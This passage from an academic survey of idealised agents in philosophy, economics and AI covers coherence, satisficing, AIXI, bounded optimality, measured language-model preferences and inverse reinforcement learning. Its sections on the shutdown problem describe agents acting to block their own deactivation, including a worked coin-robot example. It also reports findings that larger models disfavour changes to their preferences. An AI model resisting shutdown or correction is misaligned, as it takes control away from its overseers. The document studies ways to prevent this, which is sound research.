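| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.7125 | 0.0125 |

De Bona and Staffel proved that moving any part of the way directly towards the nearest coherent credences makes a person more accurate, whether the claim is true or false. The first three rows show such a move. *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) shows that some ways of approaching coherence also reduce the possible sure loss. She can therefore benefit from getting closer to the ideal without reaching it, which is what a defender of approximation needs.

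The guarantee does not cover every reduction in incoherence. The credences in the last row are much closer to coherence than those in the first, but they are far less accurate if the claim is true. Still, the person in the last row is missing a smaller guaranteed improvement. On the Brier measure, a person's distance from coherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that she could be certain of getting by changing her credences, which is 0.02 in the first row and only 0.00125 in the last. But it is not clear that this difference makes the person in the last row a better believer when her credences may be much further from the truth.

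The connection with good decisions is also loose. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that being open to a Dutch book shows that someone's credences guide her actions worse than they need to, but that the size of the possible loss is a poor measure of how much worse. Suppose the claim is true and someone offers a single bet on it that costs 30p and returns £1. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 accepts and gains 70p, while the person in the last row refuses. Most of us are offered single bets more often than we meet bookmakers who know all our credences. The article proposes measuring practical value with scoring rules too. If the practical and epistemic rules are similar enough, some small move towards coherence is certain to improve both practical and epistemic value.

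Repairing one inconsistency at a time is riskier. Suppose the organiser of a village fête has a credence of 0.6 in each of four statements, and knows that the match and the fair will both be cancelled if it rains and will both go ahead if it doesn't.

| | Rain | No rain | Match cancelled | Fair cancelled | Largest sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| After lowering "rain" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
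| After lowering "no rain" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

She notices that her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.2, and lowers the first to 0.4. The two now obey the laws of probability, but her possible loss has doubled. A bookmaker can buy a £1 bet on rain from her for 40p and sell her one on the cancellation of the match for 60p, which costs her 20p whatever the weather. He can also sell her bets on no rain and on the cancellation of the fair for 60p each, which costs her another 20p. As with the gambler, correcting one error has made the remaining ones more expensive.

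De Bona and Staffel avoid the problem by adjusting all the credences together. The organiser then has to find the nearest coherent credences, which requires knowing how all her statements are logically related. This is easy for four statements about rain, but Cherniak's work on consistency shows how quickly such checking becomes unmanageable as the number of statements grows. Even logical induction guarantees coherence only in the long run. The theorems establish that an incoherent person could always improve her credences, but whether she should look for the improvement depends on how much time and effort the search would take.

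### Satisficing and the regress of deliberation

Economists and psychologists have built models of agents for whom thinking and searching use up time and other resources. *Introduction* (Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati 2014), which opens a journal issue on this kind of *bounded rationality*, traces most research on it to a 1955 article by Herbert Simon. Simon proposed that people often choose an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best, which he later called *satisficing*. In one of his examples, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price each day and takes the best offer above it.

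Suppose that each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, that the seller must accept or refuse it at once, and that each offer costs £2,000 to obtain.

| Acceptable price | Average sale price | Average number of offers | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £250,000 | £275,000 | 2 | £271,000 |
| £270,000 | £285,000 | 3.3 | £278,333 |
| £280,000 | £290,000 | 5 | £280,000 |
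| £290,000 | £295,000 | 10 | £275,000 |

An ideal agent who could obtain offers for free would wait for one very close to £300,000. A real seller who imitated this agent would do badly. Even holding out for £290,000 would leave her with less, on average, than holding out for £270,000. Her best minimum price is £280,000, because once she has an offer of £280,000, another would raise the sale price by £2,000 on average, exactly what it costs to obtain. A satisficer doesn't need to know this, because setting her minimum £10,000 too low loses her less than £2,000 on average.

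Satisficing differs from maximising with search costs included. To work out the figure of £280,000, the seller would need to know the distribution of offers, and the calculation takes effort too. She could first ask whether the calculation is worth doing, but answering that question also takes effort, so she could ask whether it is worth answering, and so on without end. If a rational person had to decide how long to deliberate before deliberating, she could never start.

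The cyclist can escape this regress by stopping without calculating when to stop, for instance out of habit. An observer might later work out that she stopped at the right time, even though she did not. This relies on the distinction between a standard for judging choices and a procedure for making them. A rough limit on the value of further deliberation is also often enough. If she can see that two policies differ by no more than £10 in any likely case, she knows without further deliberation that comparing them cannot be worth more than £10 of her time.

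Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study simple rules that people might follow in place of maximising. Under their "Take-The-Best" rule, someone comparing two options looks first at the most reliable cue. If it favours one option, she chooses that one, and if not, she goes on to the next cue. A cyclist choosing between two locks with the same police rating might then compare the weight of the steel and choose on that basis, without comparing prices.

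Researchers disagree about whether success with such rules makes them rational. In the same journal issue, Nathan Berg argued that we should judge a rule by how well people fare when they use it in a particular environment. He found no empirical evidence of a close connection between internally consistent choices and well-being. Wade Hands replied that there is also little evidence that simple rules bring lasting benefits, and still only weak evidence that they are easier to follow. Berg's objection matters for approximation because it would be a mistake to assume that more consistent choosers are better off. Money pumps show only that inconsistent choosers can lose money if someone is able to exploit them.

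### Removing idealisations one at a time

Simon started from what people can do, whereas Weirich starts from the ideal agent and removes one idealisation at a time. Even after he drops the assumptions that the agent has full information and can process considerations without limit, he still assumes that she has finitely many options, can give each a precise utility, and has no option infinitely better than another. He regards a model with no idealisations as an elusive goal.

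Weirich's method assumes that whatever makes a choice rational in the model works the same way in the real world, where other factors join it, just as a larger volume tends to lower the pressure of a gas even if a rising temperature counteracts it. The theory of the second best gives a reason to check this assumption. In a model where agents value prizes correctly, a more accurate probability improves the gambler's choices. If we drop that idealisation and she values prizes at half their worth, the same correction makes her refuse a good gamble.

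Weirich defends a form of separability for the step in his method where agents start evaluating only an option's consequences. One possible objection is that the past can affect what a consequence is worth. For example, someone who wants to be the first king of Antarctica will value becoming king only if there has been no king before. Weirich replies that the consequence is then "becoming the first king", and that its value in itself does not vary with the past.

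This is a good defence of leaving shared events out of a calculation. It doesn't show that a person's errors are independent, so she can't infer from it that removing one will help. Weirich does not claim otherwise, since he is generalising principles for agents who reason well given their limits. Someone with several bad habits needs further advice about the order in which to correct them.

### Resource-rational analysis

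*Resource-rational analysis* treats the choice of how to think as a problem with an optimal solution. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the approach in a 2020 article of that name. In simplified form, they look for the procedure

h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

where H is the set of procedures that the person's mind can carry out, u is the utility of the result, and the cost covers time and mental effort. Researchers specify the problem, the available procedures and their costs, and then work out the best procedure. They compare its predictions with behaviour and revise their assumptions if these do not match. Computer scientists use a similar standard for machines, which they call bounded optimality.

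*One and Done?* (2014), by Edward Vul and colleagues, showed why a very short deliberation can be optimal. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first is right with probability p. A person does not know p but can call examples to mind, each of which favours the first answer with probability p. She goes with the majority. If every value of p is equally likely, then with an odd number k of examples her chance of being right is

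3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2))

The agent's chance of a right answer is about 67 per cent with one example, 70 per cent with three and 71 per cent with five. Even someone who knew p exactly would be right only 75 per cent of the time. If the agent gains 100 points for a right answer and loses 2 for each example, she averages 64.7 points if she stops after one example, 64 after three and 61.4 after five, so she should stop after one. If a right answer gains her 1,000 points, she should continue to nine.

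A 2008 experiment by Robin Hau and colleagues bears on this prediction. Participants learned about pairs of gambles by drawing outcomes from each as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money. They typically drew very few, with a median of 11, but the median rose to 33 in a second study with payoffs ten times as large. People did search more when more was at stake, as the analysis predicts. However, the figures come from separate studies, and a higher median does not show that 33 was the best number of draws.

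The approach is hard to test because a researcher who can choose both the procedures in H and their costs can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal. The costs therefore need independent evidence. Finding h* can also be harder than the person's original problem. Lieder and Griffiths do not require her to find it, since evolution and learning may already have done much of the searching. But h* is then a standard for judging her thinking, and she would restart the regress if she tried to follow the formula as advice.

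Thorstad applies similar ideas to inquiry. Like Simon, he asks in *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024) how people should form beliefs, as well as which beliefs they should have. In *The Accuracy-Coherence Tradeoff in Cognition*, he argues that people with limited cognitive abilities often have to choose between coherence and accuracy. It is easier to be coherent when using simple strategies, or a single strategy for every problem, but complex and varied strategies often give more accurate answers.

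For example, suppose the cyclist uses police figures to estimate a 5 per cent chance of theft within a year, and her memory of local thefts to estimate a 1 per cent chance within a month. If she thinks that months are equally risky and independent of one another, these estimates conflict, because 1 per cent a month implies about 11 per cent a year. Suppose also that the police figures are right. She could become coherent by relying on memory for both estimates, but her yearly estimate would get much worse. Deriving the monthly estimate from the yearly one would make her coherent and more accurate, but it takes more work. Over hundreds of questions, she may do better to spend that time gathering evidence. De Bona and Staffel's theorems are consistent with this, because they compare sets of credences without including the work of changing from one to another.

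### Heuristic models are idealised too

Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that the psychological mechanisms in the behavioural and heuristic models he examines are too demanding for real people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. If he is right, these models do not replace the ideal agent with a realistic one. He therefore rejects the contrast that members of Gigerenzer's programme often draw between their own rules, which they say describe actual mental processes, and expected utility theory, which describes people only *as if* they were maximising.

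The rule Take-The-Best is easy to use once someone has ranked the cues by reliability, but the ranking may be hard to obtain. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule in 1996 by using it to judge which of two German cities was larger, with nine cues for 83 cities. There are 3,403 pairs of cities, so ranking the cues by checking each on every pair would take more than 30,000 comparisons. A person might use a rougher ranking or copy someone else's, but then the model no longer describes how she got the ranking.

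Moscati still defends these as-if models, on the basis of a form of scientific antirealism on which a model can be worth using even if the mechanisms it posits are not real. But his argument removes one reason for telling people to imitate the agent in a heuristic model, namely that this agent, unlike the ideal one, thinks as they already do. A cyclist who wants to choose locks by Take-The-Best still has to ask whether her own ranking of the cues is good enough for the rule to work.

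## Ideal agents as designs for AI and as predictions about it

Computer scientists also use ideal agents as specifications of what a machine should do, which engineers try to meet or approximate, and as forecasts of how very capable machines will behave, whether or not anyone has designed them that way. Colyvan made his argument about logic, epistemology and decision theory, but it seems to extend to both of these uses. If an assumption is only a convenience, engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Forecasters need evidence that machines will satisfy the assumption, and an argument that machines should satisfy it doesn't provide that evidence.

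### AIXI

The best-known specification is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) produced in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining two theories. Sequential decision theory finds the best series of actions for an agent that already knows the probability of each response from its environment. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those probabilities to an agent that knows only what it has observed so far.

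AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. It chooses its action by the rule

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces show what each operation ranges over, and "arg max" means the action with the highest total. The remaining symbols are:

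- m is the last cycle, so rₖ + … + rₘ is all the reward still to come.
- U is a universal computer, one that can run any program.
- q is a program that might describe the environment. The last sum includes q only if U, running q with the actions a₁…aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight.

The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. AIXI averages over everything the environment might do next and assumes that it will itself take the best action in every later cycle.

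Suppose that one cycle is left and that only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed, though in fact infinitely many would. One is 10 bits long and the other 12, so their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, pushing a lever earns a reward of 1 and pulling it earns nothing, while under the longer one, pulling earns 3 and pushing earns nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for pushing and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for pulling, so AIXI pushes.

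Hutter describes AIXI's major drawback as being uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out its choices, however much time and memory it has. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* attributes this to the theory covering infinitely many possible environments. That cannot be the whole explanation, since we can calculate some infinite sums exactly, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The deeper difficulty is finding the programs that belong in the sum. A computer could run all the candidates side by side and add a program's weight whenever its output matches the history. But some candidates run for a long time without any output, and no algorithm can always determine whether such a program will ever produce any. The running total rises towards the right value, but in general we cannot calculate how far it still has to go.

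Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no algorithm can approximate AIXI, even in the weak sense of revising its answer until it settles on AIXI's action. If two actions are almost equally good, the algorithm may never settle which is better. But an algorithm can settle on an action within any chosen margin of the best, so the idealisation is less of a problem for someone who only wants a good action. Practical versions are much more modest. One that Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011 learned small games, including a simplified Pac-Man.

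AIXI's designer has to choose a universal computer U, although Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". The choice affects the length of each program, which depends on the language in which it is written. For prediction this hardly matters in the long run, because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, and enough data will outweigh any initial preference for the wrong program.

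An agent that acts may never collect those data. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed universal computers on which AIXI behaves very badly. For example, the shortest programs in a computer's language might describe a world where the agent never receives any reward again if it moves. If staying idle earns 0.1 per cycle, and AIXI assigns a probability of 0.95 to losing all future reward by moving, it will stay idle even if moving would otherwise earn 1 per cycle, because 0.05 × 1 is less than 0.1. While it stays idle, it never finds out that moving was safe. Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of U can make AIXI follow almost any policy in this way, provided the policy keeps earning some reward.

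Their result also affects the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the usual measure of intelligence, due to Shane Legg and Hutter, as an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. But simplicity is relative to U, so for some choices of U the idle agent has nearly the highest score too. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter had hoped for a model of optimal agency with no parameters. Anyone who treats AIXI's preference for short programs as a norm now has to explain which language a rational agent ought to use to measure a program's length.

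### What AIXI leaves out

Even with unlimited computing power, a real machine would differ from AIXI because it is part of the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare agents like AIXI to someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, affects it only through the controls, and can hold all of it in mind. They discuss four kinds of problem that AIXI avoids because it is separate from its environment.

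Choice is one of them. The player's options are whatever the controls allow, but a machine that knows its own program may be able to work out what it is going to do. Suppose it must take either £5 or £10. If it proved that it would take the £5, it could also prove "if I take the £10, I will get nothing", because classical logic counts any "if" statement as true when its first part is false. It might then take the £5 because of this second proof.

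The machine also has to represent a world larger than itself. AIXI considers every computable environment in full detail, whereas a robot's memory is a small part of the world it would have to describe. Even AIXI could not represent a world that contained AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable.

AIXI never changes, but a real machine may rewrite its program or build a successor, and would then have to judge whether something more intelligent than itself will keep to its aims. AIXI also has no parts, while a real machine has parts that can fail or, if they can themselves search and plan, pursue different goals from the machine as a whole.

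These idealisations look degenerate on Hooker's distinction. A faster computer comes closer to AIXI's computing power, but it is just as much part of the world as a slow one. The formula assumes that the agent will compute the same maximum in every later cycle, so it cannot represent an event that changes the agent's reasoning. Engineers will not get nearer to a theory of such events by approximating AIXI more closely.

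### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different specification in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, published in 1995. Where AIXI is defined by the best action in each situation, they look for the best program that a particular machine can run:

l* = the l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs that can run on it, E is the environment, and V is the expected performance of the program l in that environment. A program that satisfies this condition is *bounded optimal*. A machine with finite memory can store only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be bounded optimal.

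One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters by reading the addresses. Suppose a letter arrives every second, and the machine loses any letter that arrives while it is busy. One program takes half a second per letter and reads 90 per cent of addresses correctly. Another reads 99 per cent correctly but takes two seconds, so it handles only every other letter and sorts 49.5 per cent of the mail correctly. The faster program is therefore better. On a machine four times as fast, the slower program takes half a second and is the better choice. An ideal agent that reads every address instantly would not help an engineer choose between the two programs.

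Finding the best program is usually too difficult, and a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, say 3, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any program does on the original machine.

Bounded optimality drops the assumption of unlimited computation but keeps several others. The designer still has to know what environments the machine will face and how to measure success in them, and has to search for the program. Resource-rational analysis requires the same of psychologists, but a designer can do it more easily because the search can take place before the machine has to act. Russell and Subramanian say that their third claim, that the study of bounded optimality could usefully define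 the whole field of AI, may or may not last. Bounded optimality is still a more useful specification than AIXI for anyone programming a real machine.

### The argument from exploitation

If nobody is likely to build an ideal agent, one might still expect capable machines to turn into something like one. Harris, in a summary of the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. In outline, the argument is:

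1. Any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is open to exploitation by a money pump.
2. Capable machines will not be open to exploitation.
3. So capable machines will satisfy the axioms, and will act as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. Knowing this, we can predict what they will do.

Bales rejects the first, second and fourth claims. The first is already doubtful, since the money pumps for the axioms depend on disputed premises and there is no money pump for continuity. Elliott Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorems many writers on AI cite in defence of the first claim prove only that an agent who satisfies the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems do not show, as these writers claim, that an agent will choose options worse than others available to it unless it maximises expected utility.

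Thornley adds that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by following a rule never to choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the graduate may give up the medical post for the orchestra, but will not then take the medical post at a lower salary. Gustafsson objects that rational people ignore options they no longer have. Even if that is true, it does not affect forecasts about AI, because programmers could give a machine the rule, and the machine would then avoid the loss whether or not philosophers considered it rational.

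The argument for using ideal agents to predict what AI will be like is that developers will put enormous effort into making machines competent and will discard those that make serious mistakes. Bales replies that competition has not removed exploitable preferences elsewhere. For example, many successful companies have boards that decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, where a board prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

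Being exploitable in this sense does no harm unless someone knows about the machine's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the right goods to trade. A person who meets these conditions may have easier methods, such as lying to the machine. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could have gone into improving the machine's knowledge, and full consistency is computationally infeasible for fine-grained descriptions of the world.

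Bales accepts that there will be some pressure towards consistency, especially where exploitation is likely. Some evidence supports this weaker claim. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites findings that language models' violations of rationality can have real consequences, including trades that extract value from the model, and that developers can reduce these violations. A company would presumably fix a shopping assistant that kept paying to swap the same three products, but it might never discover that the assistant had inconsistent preferences about things that nobody trades.

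The fourth claim fails for a mathematical reason. Take a machine that pays £1 to exchange an apple for a banana, £1 to exchange the banana for a carrot, and £1 to exchange the carrot for the apple. Its preferences seem to form a cycle. But they do not if it wants an apple on Monday, a banana on Tuesday, a carrot on Wednesday and an apple again on Thursday, and considers each change worth the money. In general, let h* be everything that a machine in fact does, and let

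u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

The machine maximises this function whatever it does, even if it does nothing. The claim that a machine maximises expected utility is informative only if we know something about the utilities, for instance that they depend only on how much money the machine has at the end.

This is a problem for the whole argument. If a machine's utilities may depend on anything, the swaps with fruit and vegetables don't show that it has lost anything by its own standards, and the first claim fails. If they may depend only on certain outcomes, the conclusion is informative, but it rests on an assumption about the machine's preferences that the axioms don't supply. Omohundro also predicted that most goal-seeking systems would protect themselves and acquire resources. That is plausible for a machine whose utilities depend on distant results in the world, but much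 less so for one whose only goal is to finish its current task and stop.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can now test the forecast on existing AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards the first. A "preference" here is a tendency to choose one outcome over another, which does not require the model to feel anything.

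They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84 per cent of the time. A good fit shows that one ranking of the outcomes, with some noise, can account for most of the choices.

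The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

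Some of the fitted utilities were alarming. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues did not take this to show that the models would actively resist such a change.

The order of the options is one source of doubt. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives each option a probability of 50 per cent, which counts as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a person with no preference may also always take the first option. But an agent with a gap in its preferences would have to pick something too, so the format cannot distinguish a gap from indifference. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how decisively a model chooses, while *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language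 Models* (2026) measures it by the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on offer. Neither measure tests completeness as decision theorists define it. That would require improving one option slightly and checking whether the model's choice changes.

The choices about human lives are also hard to interpret. The prompt describes the options as observations and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. Reading that doctors have saved someone in Norway from malaria might suggest that malaria has reached Norway, which would be bad news even for a reader who valued every life equally. The exchange rates may also depend on snap judgements. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that the rates come much closer to one-to-one when a model can reason before it answers.

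### Tests from 2026

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices may not describe values that carry over to new ones. They therefore took some of the same outcomes and wrote a ladder of seven slightly different versions of each, from least to most desirable. A ladder about wildlife, for instance, might run from a reserve that barely slows the loss of a species to one that saves it. They kept 100 ladders and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose each version at least as often as the one below it.

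When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. In comparisons with the other statements, however, only 59.5 per cent of the series of seven rose without a reversal.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
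| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the medium-sized one, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more than size, although GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning. The results also varied by topic. With reasoning, 89 per cent of the series about life and species rose without a reversal, compared with 39 per cent of those about personal freedom.

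The test is very strict, because a series fails if any version loses even one more comparison out of 20 than the version below it. The best-fitting series that never falls still explained about 93 per cent of the variation in the results. A utility function therefore predicts most of these choices well, as Mazeika and colleagues found, but it is less reliable for small differences. This probably doesn't matter when forecasting which of two very different outcomes a model will choose, but it does matter to anyone who relies on a model to compare policies that differ only slightly in quality.

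Choosing between descriptions of imaginary outcomes has no consequences for the model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then made them carry out the one they chose. Models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from the website Quora. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models. Two differences between the studies may explain why the results for GPT-5.4 seem to conflict with this finding. Wang and colleagues compared models over a much wider range of ability, and avoiding cycles among different kinds of question is easier than ranking seven similar statements.

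A model that ranks outcomes consistently will not necessarily work towards those it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held out from the fitting, across seven models. Yet Wang and colleagues report that trying to use models' preferences to motivate better work had no reliable effect. They also cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, as finding only moderate coherence in decisions under uncertainty. An expected utility maximiser would be expected to act on its preferences as well as state them, so these results count against the forecast for present models more than an occasional preference cycle does.

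A further possibility is that a single model has several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models make repeated choices about jokes, city populations, radioactive half-lives and whom a runaway car should hit. If a model has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, its choices must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

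if p(A over B) ≥ ½ and p(B over C) ≥ ½, then p(A over C) ≥ the larger of the two

In nearly every case, the models violated this condition far more than chance would explain. Chawla and colleagues suggest that each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, just as voters who each have transitive preferences can together produce a majority cycle. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human respondents.

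However, choices can violate their condition without forming a cycle. If A's utility has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and hardly vary, A beats B 63 per cent of the time, B almost always beats C, and A beats C only 75 per cent of the time, so the ranking is still transitive. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model allows for such violations because it lets some utilities vary more than others. These choices would also pass the weaker test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which requires only that a model choose the higher-ranked option at least half the time.

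Some of the violations are real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. However, several models also seemed to have more than one ranking of cities by population, which a difference in values can hardly explain, so some of the apparent rankings may be different ways of guessing.

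### Leaving out completeness on purpose

An engineer might prefer a machine that doesn't satisfy the axioms. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will let people switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises the difficulty he is trying to solve, which concerns agents that can influence whether someone presses a button that deactivates them. He assumes, among other things, that their preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer, that they prefer higher chances of better results, and that they plan by reasoning backwards from later choices. Under these assumptions, an agent will act to prevent the button being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. Many agents would have this preference, since they can achieve more of almost any goal while running.

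Making an agent indifferent to shutdown could remove its reason to resist, but if its preferences are complete, a small improvement to one option can remove the indifference. Suppose a robot that collects coins is indifferent between stopping at noon with two coins and running until evening with five. If it also prefers six coins to five when it runs until evening, transitivity requires it to prefer running until evening with six coins to stopping at noon with two. The extra coin therefore gives it a reason to avoid being switched off at noon.

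Thornley's agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers three coins at noon to two, and six in the evening to five, but has no preference between any outcome at noon and any outcome in the evening. As with the graduate's choice between medicine and music, slightly improving either option does not create a preference.

The gaps alone do not determine what the agent will do when it is uncertain how long it will run. Suppose the robot can spend a coin to block the button.

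| | Coins if it stops at noon | Coins if it runs until evening | Chance of stopping at noon | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Block the button | 1 | 4 | 10% | 3.7 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of coins blocks the button. Thornley adds the principle that an agent should not choose an option that is worse for some length of time and better for none. Blocking the button leaves the robot with one coin fewer at noon and one fewer in the evening, so the principle rules it out. The robot can still plan well for each length of time and collect as many coins as possible.

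In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested part of the idea with simple agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. They rewarded each agent for the coins it collected, as a share of the most it could have collected in the time before shutdown. They reduced the reward if the agent had chosen one length of time more often than the others in earlier rounds. Since the agent could not remember those rounds, its best policy was to choose a length at random and then collect coins efficiently. The agents learned to do roughly this, while agents with an ordinary reward function nearly always chose the length that offered more coins.

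The experiment shows that the reward function can produce the intended behaviour in very simple agents. It is much weaker evidence about a system that can make long plans and may learn something other than what its trainers intended. The designers could also calculate the maximum number of coins on a small grid, but they would have to estimate the equivalent for most real work.

Another objection is that gaps may disappear once the agent starts planning. An agent that randomly picks one of the plans it considers acceptable, and then keeps to it, behaves just like an agent with complete preferences that favoured that plan from the start. If some acceptable plans involve disabling the button, the agent may pick one. Thornley's principle excludes plans in which the agent gives up coins to avoid shutdown, but not those in which it disables the button without giving anything up, or as a side effect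 of reaching a room with more coins.

The principle may also rule out behaviour that designers want. Like blocking the button, spending a coin's worth of time on recharging a low battery makes the robot less likely to stop at noon and leaves it with one coin fewer whichever length of time it runs. Designers could count only the button as shutdown, which would leave the robot free to prefer a charged battery to a flat one. The robot would then have to distinguish people switching it off from everything else that might stop it, including a person who removes the battery because the button has failed.

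## Idealised models of people inside AI systems

Even a robot that lets people switch it off has to work out what they want it to do. Much of its evidence comes from their choices, but choices also depend on what people believe, how far ahead they plan and whether they are paying attention. To infer what people want from their choices, a system needs a model of how wants produce choices. Most systems model people as ideal agents who make random mistakes.

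An AI system will misinterpret people if it wrongly assumes that their preferences are complete and stable. As with forecasts about machines, an argument that people ought to have such preferences is not evidence that they do.

### From choices to utilities

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that uses a person's behaviour to infer her reward function, which assigns a number to how good each step is for her. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common models of behaviour. On the optimality model, people always take the best action. On the Boltzmann model, they take better actions more often. On the maximal causal entropy model, they pursue reward while keeping their actions as random as possible.

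The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of choosing an option a as

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ_b exp(β × u(b))

where the sum covers all the available options and u(a) is the value of option a. In a series of choices, u(a) is the total reward that the person can expect if she takes a now and acts optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best option.

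Developers of chatbots use a similar rule. They ask people to compare two answers to the same question, and train a *reward model* to give each answer a score r that predicts which one people will pick. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the prediction comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

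With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule is the same formula with u in place of r. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u(A)) shows that only the gap between the utilities matters:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

We can therefore calculate the gap from the choices:

u(A) − u(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

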